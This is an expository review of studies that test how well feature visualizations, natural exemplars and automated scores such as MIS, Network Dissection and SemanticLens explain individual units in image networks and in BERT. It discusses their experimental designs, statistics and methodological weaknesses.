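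People without reference images chose correctly in 60% of trials (±3), while those shown feature visualizations did so in 67% (±4; 68% in the paper's abstract). The groups shown the other three kinds of reference image scored 66% to 67%. All four groups with references did significantly better than the group without, but feature visualizations had no significant advantage over the other kinds. Inattention is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores, because the two first authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

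Even those seven points may overstate how much people learned about the units. Zimmermann and colleagues tried simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. The first figure is the average score from three authors' judgements of where the main object was, with random guesses where they couldn't tell. A majority vote among the three would have scored 70%, higher than the average of any online group.

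These rules work because the photographs already activate the unit strongly, and whatever activates it is often a prominent object. They also explain why people without references did better than chance. An explanation should therefore get credit only for how much it improves on 60%, not 50%.

### Easy and hard units

Scores varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. People did well on the pooling unit from layer 5a, which seems to respond to combinations of yellow and black. These colours are easy to see in the references and the photographs, so it is fairly clear which square hides them. People scored clearly below 50% only on the pooling unit from layer 3b, where neither the references nor the query photographs show an obvious common element. On most of the other units, they scored close to chance or just above it.

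For most units, people scored about the same whichever references they saw, and usually not much lower without any. A high score for a particular unit may therefore mean only that its photographs made the answer easy to guess, not that feature visualization explains the unit well. Separating the two would require subtracting each unit's score without references from its score with them. With 50 answers per unit in each group, that difference would have a standard error of nearly 10 points, so most of these estimates would be too imprecise to use.

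Moving the square changed the unit's activation much more in some photographs than in others. People tended to do better when the change was large, especially for units in the pooling branch. Their performance may therefore vary between units partly because the square affects some units more than others.

The experiment used hand-picked units only for instructions, practice and attention checks. The two first authors looked through clear examples from earlier work and all the units from the second laboratory experiment, and kept the ones they found easiest. Three "very easy" units became the attention checks, and participants who got more than one wrong were excluded. These trials can't serve as a comparison with random units, because the two first authors picked easy photographs as well as easy units.

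Of the 14 easy units that the researchers used in this way, four had come up in the random draw for the second laboratory experiment, including one of the three attention checks. So the random sample did contain some very clear units, and a clear picture in an article need not show an extremely rare one. We can't tell from this list how common such units are, because the researchers stopped looking once they had enough.

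### Why the two tasks give different results

The table shows the main results alongside those from Zimmermann and colleagues' online replication of the two-photograph task. They used nine random units from the 3×3 branch and recruited 130 people for each kind of reference image.

| Experiment | Units | Participants | Feature visualizations | Natural exemplars | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
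| Two photographs, first laboratory experiment | 36 random, 9 hand-picked | 10 | 82% | 92% | about 50% |
| Two photographs, second laboratory experiment | 80 random | 23 | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Two photographs, online | 9 random | 260 | 65% | 84% | not tested |
| Hidden patch, online | 18 random | 50 per group | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

With natural exemplars, accuracy seems to depend on the task. Online participants scored 84% when they chose between two photographs but only about 66% when they predicted the effect of a square, even though the second task's 18 units included all nine from the first.

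Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and its natural exemplars are nine photographs of dogs. Someone who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to dogs will still correctly choose a dog over a teapot. But that conclusion won't help them choose when both queries show the same dog, one with its eyes covered and the other with its back covered. Only the second task requires people to separate the cause of the activation from whatever tends to occur with it.

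Feature visualization was supposed to separate the feature a unit responds to from whatever usually appears with it. For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, the optimization should produce eyes without necessarily producing the rest of the dog. If that worked well enough for people to use, feature visualizations would have beaten natural exemplars in the harder task, but they only matched them.

The drop in scores for feature visualizations, from 82% to 67%, needs a different explanation, because online participants did no better with them in the easier task (65%) than in the harder one. Much of the drop may be due to differences in expertise and practice. The laboratory participants were experts who judged 45 units in each condition and saw the correct answer every time, whereas the online participants had two practice trials and nine main ones. People may need practice to read these images.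 Many laboratory participants said they changed their strategy along the way, and the lay participants in particular found the feedback helpful. This is only a guess, because the units also differed between the experiments.

The harder task also has weaknesses. A fixed-size square can cover too little of what activates the unit, or cover other things as well, and some wrong answers must come from image pairs that really were almost equivalent. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their squares limit how precisely they can intervene, and suggest trying other interventions. So 67% isn't a direct measure of how much people understand about a typical unit.

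These results don't show whether hand-picked units would have a bigger advantage in the harder task. They might, because 67% leaves plenty of room for improvement and because a clearly bounded object should be easier to cover than a diffuse texture. Testing this would take a few dozen hand-picked and random units from the same layers, with photographs chosen by the same rule for both groups. Until then, the small difference in the two-photograph task is weak evidence about how representative published examples are when people have to predict causes.

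### Newer visualization methods

All of these experiments used the 2017 version of feature visualization, so better images might give better results. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a newer method, MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets where its peaks fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and optimizes only the phases. This prevents the image from filling with the fine-grained noise that spoils visualizations of larger networks.

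One experiment tested MACO on three networks with a version of the hidden-patch task, using data from 174 online participants. People who saw MACO images had about 2 to 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with people who saw no references, depending on whether the unimportant parts of the images were made transparent. Results for the 2017 method did not differ significantly from those with no references.

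This is a clear improvement over the older method, but the experiment covered only output units, each of which stands for a labelled ImageNet class. The 19 classes included Nile crocodiles, cowboy boots and broccoli. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the picture has the right explanation, but the unit's label already provides it. A random channel in the middle of a network has no label, and there may be no everyday word for what it responds to. The result is therefore good evidence that MACO makes recognizable pictures, but much weaker evidence that it would help with the units that the earlier experiments sampled.

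The scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones either. In a pilot, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment, and people without references got 83% right because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main experiment, they moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. The change makes the task a better test of the images and also shows how strongly the baseline depends on the units and photographs.

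*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches distributions of activations instead of maximizing one unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, it first collects the patches of real photographs that activate the unit most. It then adjusts an image until the activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those the patches produce. The method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, so grass behind a bird should have little influence on the image for a unit that responds to beaks, even if most of the photographs contain grass.

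Görgün and colleagues report that people find images from their method, VITAL, easier to understand than those from earlier methods, although complex spatial arrangements still cause trouble. Since natural exemplars did best in the two-photograph task, images modelled on them will probably do better there than the 2017 visualizations. But these images partly summarize the exemplars, so a test should also show one group the original patches. If that group does just as well, the extra computation has added nothing that people can use. Making the images would not be the main obstacle, because VITAL needs two to three minutes for a unit inside the network, or about three and a half hours for 84 random units.

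## Do the results hold across whole networks and across models?

Borowski and colleagues' two laboratory experiments covered about a hundred units, all in GoogLeNet, which is one of hundreds of published image classifiers. Testing whole networks requires either paying many participants or finding a substitute for them. An early substitute was a list of labelled concepts.

### Counting detectors with Network Dissection

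In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and others published Network Dissection. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first framework for comparing the interpretability of different networks. Network Dissection scores every channel in the layers it examines, so it needs no random sample. The scores are based on Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked where concepts such as dogs or wheels appear.

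For each channel, the method finds the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of the positions in all the images, and marks those positions. It then calculates how well the marked area M matches the area L that people labelled with a given concept:

overlap = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The overlap is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them, counted over the whole collection. A channel counts as a detector of the concept it overlaps most if that overlap is above 0.04. A network's score is the number of its channels that count as detectors.

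The share of channels that pass depends on both the activation cut-off and the overlap cut-off. Suppose that every image carries every label and that "sky" covers 20% of all pixels. The marked area covers 0.5% of the pixels, so its overlap with "sky" can't exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025. That is below the overlap cut-off of 0.04, so even a channel that responds only to sky fails. If the method marked the top 2% of positions instead, the same channel could reach 2/20 = 0.1 and pass. Polysemantic units can also pass the 0.04 cut-off. Suppose half of a channel's marked area falls on cars and half on cats, and cars cover 1% of all pixels. The overlap with "car" could then be 0.25/(0.5 + 1 − 0.25) = 0.2, so the channel would easily count as a car detector.

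The number of detectors also depends on the list of concepts. A channel that responds to whiskers can't count as a whisker detector if nobody labelled whiskers, and every concept added to the list gives every channel another chance to count as a detector. The percentage of a network's units that are detectors therefore means little without the cut-offs and the list. Colin and colleagues also object that the method equates being interpretable with matching a labelled concept. A person might easily understand a channel that matches nothing in Broden.

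### Nine networks and 84 random units from each

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues again used human judgements, this time to test whether larger networks and datasets had made units easier to understand. Larger datasets might help because networks trained on more data make mistakes that are more like people's, so they might rely on more familiar features. A larger network might also help because it has more units, so it might not have to represent several features with the same one.

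The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some comparisons changed mainly one thing, such as how the network was trained. For example, the study included a ResNet-50 trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, another trained on 400 million captioned images using a method called CLIP, and a "robust" one trained to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool it.

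Online workers did the task with two photographs, drawn from the very ends of each unit's range to make it as easy as possible. For each network and each kind of reference image, the researchers recruited people until 63 had passed all the quality checks, and each of them judged 40 units. The published dataset contains over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks, and covers 767 units. (Nine times 84 is 756, and the researchers don't explain the difference.)

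With natural exemplars, people answered correctly about 80% of the time in every network. They did worse with feature visualizations in all seven networks where these were tested. The researchers left out the other two networks, which were vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches), because they found no visualization method they trusted for them. The existing method added so much noise to the image that it amounted to a random search.

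No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored slightly lower. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Their scores with natural exemplars showed no relation to accuracy, while their scores with feature visualizations tended to fall as accuracy rose. The robust ResNet-50 had clearer visualizations than every other network except GoogLeNet, including the ordinary ResNet-50, but natural exemplars still worked far better than visualizations for it.

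Two findings from GoogLeNet also hold in other networks. People do much better than chance on randomly chosen units, and real photographs help them more than synthetic images do. This is good evidence that natural exemplars work about equally well across networks, but not that the same units appear in each.

The study also can't rule out small differences between networks. The researchers designed it to detect differences of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot, unit scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. With 84 units per network, the difference between two network averages then has a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/84) ≈ 0.023, so a gap of four points could easily be chance.

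Colin and colleagues doubt that the raw scores can be compared. They repeated the task for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still did better than guessing, scoring 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, probably by elimination. For example, one unit's least activating images show corn, so anyone can rule out the query photograph with corn in it.

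Subtracting these baselines reverses the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer is about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. This is a good reason to be wary of comparing raw scores, as Colin and colleagues warn, but subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. ResNet-50's higher baseline left 40 points of room for improvement, compared with 46 for the transformer. Both networks gained about 57% of the available room, which makes them level and fits the original conclusion rather well. With either correction, 80% overstates how much people learned from the images meant to explain the unit.

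### Does a unit's activity predict how clear it is?

Units within one network vary in clarity much more than networks do, so averages hide much of the variation. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that would identify the clear units in advance.

Neither of two measures of sparseness was meaningfully related to people's scores, although a unit that is inactive on nearly all images might plausibly respond to something very specific. The researchers measured the average share of positions in a channel's grid with a value of zero or below, and the share of photographs for which the whole grid was zero or below.

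Explanation scores didn't drop as units became more active, which counts against the idea that only units with a certain activity profile, such as rarely active ones, can be explained. An evaluator therefore has no good reason to leave out highly active units or to assume that a rarely active unit must have a clear meaning. There could still be a weak relationship, since with 84 units a correlation has to be above roughly 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance. The result also doesn't cover dead units.

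Sparseness describes how often a unit is active, not how strongly. Large activations alone do not make a unit easier to explain, because in many networks their absolute size is arbitrary. If a channel's output were ten times as large and the next layer's weights for it ten times as small, the network would compute the same thing. The ranking of photographs, the natural exemplars and the score would also stay the same.

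Layer position mattered only in the two networks trained with CLIP, where later layers were clearer than early ones. The researchers suggest very large datasets may improve later layers at the expense of early ones.

In a few networks, the units that people understood from natural exemplars also tended to be the ones they understood from feature visualizations, but this did not hold generally. Calling a unit "interpretable" therefore means that a particular kind of explanation works for it.

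### Replacing people with a similarity score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares images. The resulting Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) estimates how often a person would choose the right photograph.

The program starts from the same material as a human participant: nine images that activate the unit strongly (E⁺), nine that activate it least (E⁻), and one query photograph of each kind (q⁺ and q⁻). It measures how alike two images are with DreamSim, a similarity measure fine-tuned on human judgements. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For each query q, the program averages its similarity to the nine images in a set E, written s(q, E). It then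 asks whether the high-activation query leans towards the strongly activating images more than the low-activation query does:

d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

A standard S-shaped function turns d into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

The constant α controls the program's confidence for a given d. The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs. The researchers fitted only α to human answers, using 5% of the units that people had judged.

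They give α as 0.16, but this can't be right with the formula as printed. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so d is at most 4 and p couldn't exceed 0.66, yet many published scores are above 0.9. Presumably the program divides d by 0.16. For example, if q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating images and 0.30 to the others, while q⁻ has 0.30 and 0.35, then d = 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25, and 0.25/0.16 ≈ 1.56 gives p ≈ 0.83.

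The researchers compared the MIS with the human scores from 2023. The correlation across individual units was 0.80. They estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because human scores based on about 30 answers are noisy. The correlation across averages for whole networks was 0.98, but this is a less demanding test. Two older similarity measures did just as well on the averages, although their correlations for individual units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. The 14 averages also included several settings for two of the networks, probably the harder versions of the task, and a program can get those right by giving harder trials lower scores.

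A better test was to make predictions before collecting any answers. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the researchers took units that nobody had judged, picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to judge them. The high-MIS units were the clearest and the low-MIS units the least clear, with the random units from 2023 in between. The predicted averages were 0.99 for the clear units and about 0.6 for the unclear ones, and people's scores were close to this. So GoogLeNet contains units that people can barely explain, even with real photographs and the easiest queries.

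### More than 70 million units

The program takes less than an hour per network on an ordinary research graphics card, so the researchers ran it on all the units in the layers of interest of 835 image classifiers, more than 70 million units in total. They left out the first and last layers and any unit whose activation was practically constant. Most networks have few constant units, but in 22 of them more than 5% of the units were constant.

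With natural exemplars as the explanation, network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Much of the early work on feature visualization used GoogLeNet, so its readers would have got a slightly flattering impression of image networks in general. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower averages (a correlation of about −0.5), whereas the 2023 study had found no relationship for natural exemplars in its nine networks.

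In most networks, the scores form a single peak with a long tail towards low values. A few networks also have a second group of units that score only slightly above 0.5, which means that their most activating photographs have little visible in common. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every network, and the networks differ mainly in how low their worst units score. Hand-picked examples of clear units could therefore look equally impressive for almost any of the 835 networks.

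Depth also matters more than the 2023 study suggested. Averaged over many networks, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the layers, then rise steadily until they drop again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tend to score higher. For individual layers these relationships are weak to moderate (correlations of around 0.4 for depth in most layer types), so a study of nine networks with 84 units each could easily have missed them. Because wide and late layers contain more of the units, network averages that count every unit equally will be slightly higher than averages from the 2023 scheme, which picked a layer before picking a unit.

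The figure of 70 million probably includes many channels twice, because it covers both convolutional layers and the normalization layers that often follow them. All 835 networks were trained or at least fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the photographs also came from ImageNet, so the census covers many designs but essentially one task.

### What is lost without people

Rearranging the formula for d shows what the program actually rewards:

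d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The left bracket is large if the strongly activating images resemble the right query more than the wrong one. The right bracket is large if the least activating images resemble the wrong query. When a unit's strongly activating images are a mix that resembles both queries equally, the left bracket is zero, but the right bracket can still produce a high score if the least activating images all show corn. The program can therefore solve the task by elimination, a flaw it shares with the human version of the task. Dropping the right bracket would fix this, though the new score would need its own validation against people.

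A high score can also come from something simple. An untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units depended strongly on colour. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the dataset, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the score may fall because what the units detect becomes harder to see, rather than because the explanations get worse at describing them.

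Human participants can notice that nine very different scenes all contain something held in a hand, whereas a measure of overall visual similarity may rate the scenes as unrelated. The researchers show examples of units that the MIS overrates and others that it underrates. These errors hardly affect an average over thousands of units, but they matter to anyone who uses the score to judge a single unit.

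The researchers also warn that training networks to maximize the MIS could produce networks that score very well but are still hard to understand. The correlation with human scores was measured on networks that had not been optimized this way, so it may not hold for networks that have. The same caution applies, less severely, to the designs in the census that no human study has covered, such as some designs with two groups of units.

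### Embedding every neuron

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that also looks at every neuron instead of a sample. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a neuron most and crops them to the part that caused the activation. It then passes the crops through a network such as CLIP, which represents images and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space, and averages the results. In the ImageNet experiments, about 30 crops per neuron were enough for the average to settle.

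Each neuron then has a position in a space that also contains words, so a user can type "dog" and find the closest neurons. The tool can also label neurons from a list of concepts, and it leaves a neuron unlabelled if nothing on the list is similar enough. Unlike Network Dissection, it doesn't need people to mark pixels, but the number of neurons it labels still depends on the list and the similarity threshold.

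Dreyer and colleagues report that the tool is effective for debugging networks, for instance by finding neurons tied to misleading patterns in the training data. This doesn't require most neurons to be clear. The averaging can mislead for polysemantic units. If half of the crops show cats and half show cars, the average lies somewhere between the two and may describe neither. The tool therefore separately measures how clear, polysemantic and redundant neurons are.

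It also proposes a test of whether the same units appear in different networks. For each neuron in network A, the test finds the most similar neuron in network B, then averages these similarities. This score needs a baseline, because the best match among 10,000 neurons will usually be closer than the best among 1,000, even if the resemblance is accidental. The score also depends on the direction of the comparison, since all of a small network's neurons may have close matches in a large network while many of the large network's neurons have none in the small one.

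### Vision transformers in 2026

Colin and colleagues tested people on units from six vision transformers. The units were sparse autoencoder latents from the end of each network. Two of the networks were trained to classify labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

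The researchers chose these latents using 559 ImageNet photographs of different kinds of things. For each photograph, they took the three latents that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, excluding any that were active on more than 10% of image patches. This produced between 545 and 1,305 different latents per network, or 7% to 26% of those available. The results therefore describe influential latents, and a typical latent could be more or less clear.

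Participants saw a MACO visualization, nine natural exemplars and heatmaps of where the latent was active on them. In one experiment, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. In the other experiment, they described the latent in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. In neither task could participants answer by ruling out a wrong photograph, which was the main weakness of the older design. In total, 377 people passed the checks and gave about 13,400 responses. The table gives the median scores for clicking and agreement, and participants' confidence in their descriptions.

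| Network | Learned from | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

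All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both measures, so confidence is poor evidence that an explanation works.

The selection of latents may have favoured the two classifiers. The researchers picked latents that matter for naming ImageNet objects, which is close to what the classifiers had learned to do, so the classifiers' most influential latents may correspond to nameable objects more often. Choosing latents that matter for other tasks, such as judging depth, might change the ranking. Using the same photographs for all six networks made the comparison fairer but couldn't remove any such advantage.

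Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance. Six networks are too few to show this, since a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be statistically significant. Their correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not significant but is almost the same as in the MIS census of 835 networks. The two studies used different units and tasks, so the match may be a coincidence, but the new data don't contradict a moderate decline in interpretability as accuracy rises.

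They did find that locality, the degree to which a latent's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image, strongly predicted scores. Networks with more concentrated latents had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicking and 0.82 for agreement. In the 2023 study, the local contrast of a unit's activation had almost no relationship with its score. Both results could hold, because the 2023 study compared units within each network, while the 2026 study compared the averages of six networks. Networks with concentrated latents could have clearer latents on average for some other reason, such as how they were trained, even if concentration makes no difference between two latents in the same network. The tasks also differ, and a small, well-defined spot directly helps someone who has to click on it. Colin and colleagues have scores for thousands of individual latents, so they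 could check whether locality also predicts clarity within each network.

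## Do explanations built from the strongest activations cover weaker ones?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged photographs from the two ends of a unit's range. They could do this well without knowing how the unit responds in between, because one can infer very little about a function's other values from its maximum.

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on photographs of snow, 7 on photographs of dogs and 0 on everything else. Among 1,000 photographs, 10 show snow and 100 show dogs. All nine natural exemplars will show snow, and so will a feature visualization that finds the true maximum. But dogs account for 700 of the unit's total activation of 800. The caption "dogs" therefore describes the unit's activation across all 1,000 photographs much better than "snow" does, although it leaves out the photographs that activate the unit most. Measured by the squared correlation between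 caption and activation, "dogs" explains about 81% of the variance in activation and "snow" only about 16%.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe a neuron that responds to different concepts at high and lower activations. They divided the activations of neuron 136, in the last block of ResNet-50, into eight equal intervals and checked which ImageNet classes fell into each. The highest intervals contain snow and skiing, and lower ones contain dog-like animals. Another neuron, 140, responds to birds across the whole range, but to different kinds at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng chose both neurons as illustrations, so these examples can't show how common either pattern is.

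### Harder queries

In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this problem on people by repeating the two-photograph task for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained with CLIP. They kept the same extreme reference images and changed only the query photographs. In the original task, the high query ranked between 181st and 200th out of about a million photographs. In the harder versions, it came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, or roughly rank 10,000, 50,000 or 150,000. The low query also came from less extreme activations, at the other end of the range.

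With natural exemplars, accuracy fell sharply at the first step and was lower still in the harder versions. With feature visualizations, it fell close to the 50% expected from guessing at the first step, and the researchers didn't test them further. They call this first step a slight increase in difficulty. It moves the query about fifty times further down the ranking, but a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Someone using an explanation would surely want it to cover such a photograph.

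Almost every unit became harder to predict, and units that were clear in the easy task did not reliably stay clear. Some of that instability must be noise, because each score is based on only about 30 answers. Even so, a high score on extreme photographs does not reliably indicate that a particular unit will be clear on less extreme ones.

The drop probably exaggerates how badly the explanations fail. The two queries are closer together in activation, so the difference between them would be subtler even to someone who understood the unit perfectly. The low query is also harder to rule out, because it no longer comes from the same extreme as the low references. Using a more moderate high query but leaving the low query at the extreme would keep the low query as easy to rule out as before, and would better estimate how well the explanation covers moderate activations.

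### Can a single peak hide two behaviours?

Zimmermann and colleagues consider whether the harder task is fair. It would be unfair if a unit's activations formed one large group and a small separate group at the very top, each corresponding to a different behaviour, because participants would then see references from one behaviour and queries from the other. The researchers argue that the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so the harder queries should reflect the same behaviour as the easy ones.

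The plots behind this reply cover 15 random units from GoogLeNet, whereas the experiment used two versions of ResNet-50. The larger problem is that a distribution can have a single peak even when two different things produce it. Suppose half of a unit's inputs show cats and half show cars, and the activations for each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The combined distribution has one peak as long as the two averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly that distance, a cut-off halfway between them would still sort 84% of the inputs correctly. A small group at the top is even easier to miss. If 100 photographs of snow activate a unit more strongly than a few thousand photographs of dogs, the number of photographs can fall smoothly as activation rises, even though the content changes from dogs to snow.

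So the reply doesn't rule out separate behaviours. But the objection matters less than it seems if the aim is to test whether explanations hold across the activation range. If moderate activations do come from something different, the strongest images don't explain them, and low scores are the correct result, not the participants' fault.

### Different texts, different top examples

Even the strongest examples depend on which dataset someone searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number in its final layer as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages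 were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. Those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Someone who searched only one of these collections would have found a consistent pattern and probably believed that it explained the neuron.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers examined randomly selected neurons on four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets but only 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct ones on average. The sample is small, and the average may rest on fewer than the 25 neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues report annotating, because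 their results list only 25 sets of top sentences across all four datasets.

They suggest three causes. The datasets cover different kinds of language and occupy different regions of BERT's space, so each has its own most extreme sentences. BERT also places similar sentences near each other, so the ten furthest in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. This would explain why random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, showed patterns as often as single neurons (82%). Finally, some annotators found many more patterns than others, with one recording 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

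Part of the illusion arises because a neuron's top activations can fall in different ranges on different datasets. The researchers compared the top ten activations from two datasets and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all of one dataset's top ten sentences activated the neuron less than any of the other's, so a "top example" could be a fairly ordinary activation for the neuron as a whole. Pooling the datasets would correct this, but it would also hide what the neuron does on the dataset with weaker activations. Even where the ranges overlap, sentences with similar activations can have different themes, so the exact activation wouldn't identify the theme.

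Some of BERT's neurons have a stable relationship with how often certain words occur. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of activations to the highest in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. The most consistent words included "can", "is" and "are". Someone reading the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is unlikely to notice a gradual change in how often "can" occurs.

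The study covered one model, mostly its final layer, and one way of representing sentences. Its results are still a good reason to distrust exemplars from a single dataset, and almost all the image studies took theirs from ImageNet.

### Explanations for the whole range

One remedy is to explain each part of the activation range separately. Network Dissection labels only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, and Mu and Andreas (2020) extended it to label them with short logical formulas such as "water OR river". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) applies these formulas to the rest of the range. It groups a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, it searches for the formula of up to three concepts that best overlaps the active parts of the images. A shortcut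 in the search reduced the average time per formula from over an hour to less than two minutes, so finding all five takes no longer than finding one did before.

The researchers used a ResNet18 trained on photographs of scenes. The table shows their average overlap and coverage for each activation range. Overlap is the same measure as in Network Dissection, and coverage is the share of the range's activations that fall on the labelled concept.

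| Range | Overlap | Coverage | Units with only a default label | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% | 13.8% |

The average overlap over the five ranges is 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the formulas that cover only the top 0.5%. Most of this improvement comes from the weakest ranges, where the labels mean very little. A typical one is "black OR blue OR grey", which fits nearly every image. The method produces the same labels for untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as its default labels when activations are effectively random.

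The middle ranges, 3 and 4, are more informative. Almost no unit there has only a default label, and the formulas overlap the activations slightly better than those for the strongest range do. Sometimes they describe the same thing as the strongest range's formulas, but more loosely. For instance, unit 455 responds to streets at several levels, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. In contrast, the labels for unit 368 are a windmill, a closet and an amusement park at different levels. Showing only the top range would badly misrepresent unit 368, though it would do little harm for unit 455.

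La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere across five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% in the top range alone. Part of this increase is expected, because a unit counts as polysemantic if any of its labels are unrelated, and five ranges give more chances for that to happen. If each range had an independent 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would qualify. The judgements were also subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. The remaining 15% of units, whose labels were related at every level, may be the more useful figure.

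Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas with three concepts each are hard for anyone to understand. They describe a unit as a weighted sum instead. First, an image-and-text network called SigLIP estimates how likely it is that each concept is present in each photograph. The method then looks for a few concepts, at most ten, and weights that best predict the unit's activation on all the photographs:

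predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

For the invented unit at the start of this section, the explanation would be 10 · P(snow) + 7 · P(dog). If SigLIP assigns a photograph a 90% probability of showing a dog and 0% of showing snow, the explanation predicts an activation of 6.3, while the caption "snow" would predict 0. With perfect concept estimates, the sum would account for all of the variance instead of 16%. The real explanation of neuron 136 starts with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Older methods described only these top activations and left out the dogs.

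Real units gain less than the invented one. Oikarinen and Weng explained every neuron in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer and tested the explanations on 10,000 photographs not used to write them. A different version of SigLIP predicted the activations from the explanations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.38 for their method and 0.19 for the best older one, CLIP-Dissect. Squaring these figures gives roughly 14% and 4% of the variance, so the longer explanations capture about four times as much but still leave most of it unexplained. Across models, the correlation ranged from 0.50 for a classifier of small images to 0.22 for a large vision transformer.

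They also replaced each neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's performance, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the neuron's average. The new method scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Some of the improvement probably comes from longer explanations, since the older methods give one phrase per neuron and the new one gives up to ten concepts. Fitting a single concept to the neuron's whole activation range would show how much of the gain comes from covering that range. Explanations of language-model neurons also score poorly when researchers test them on random text.

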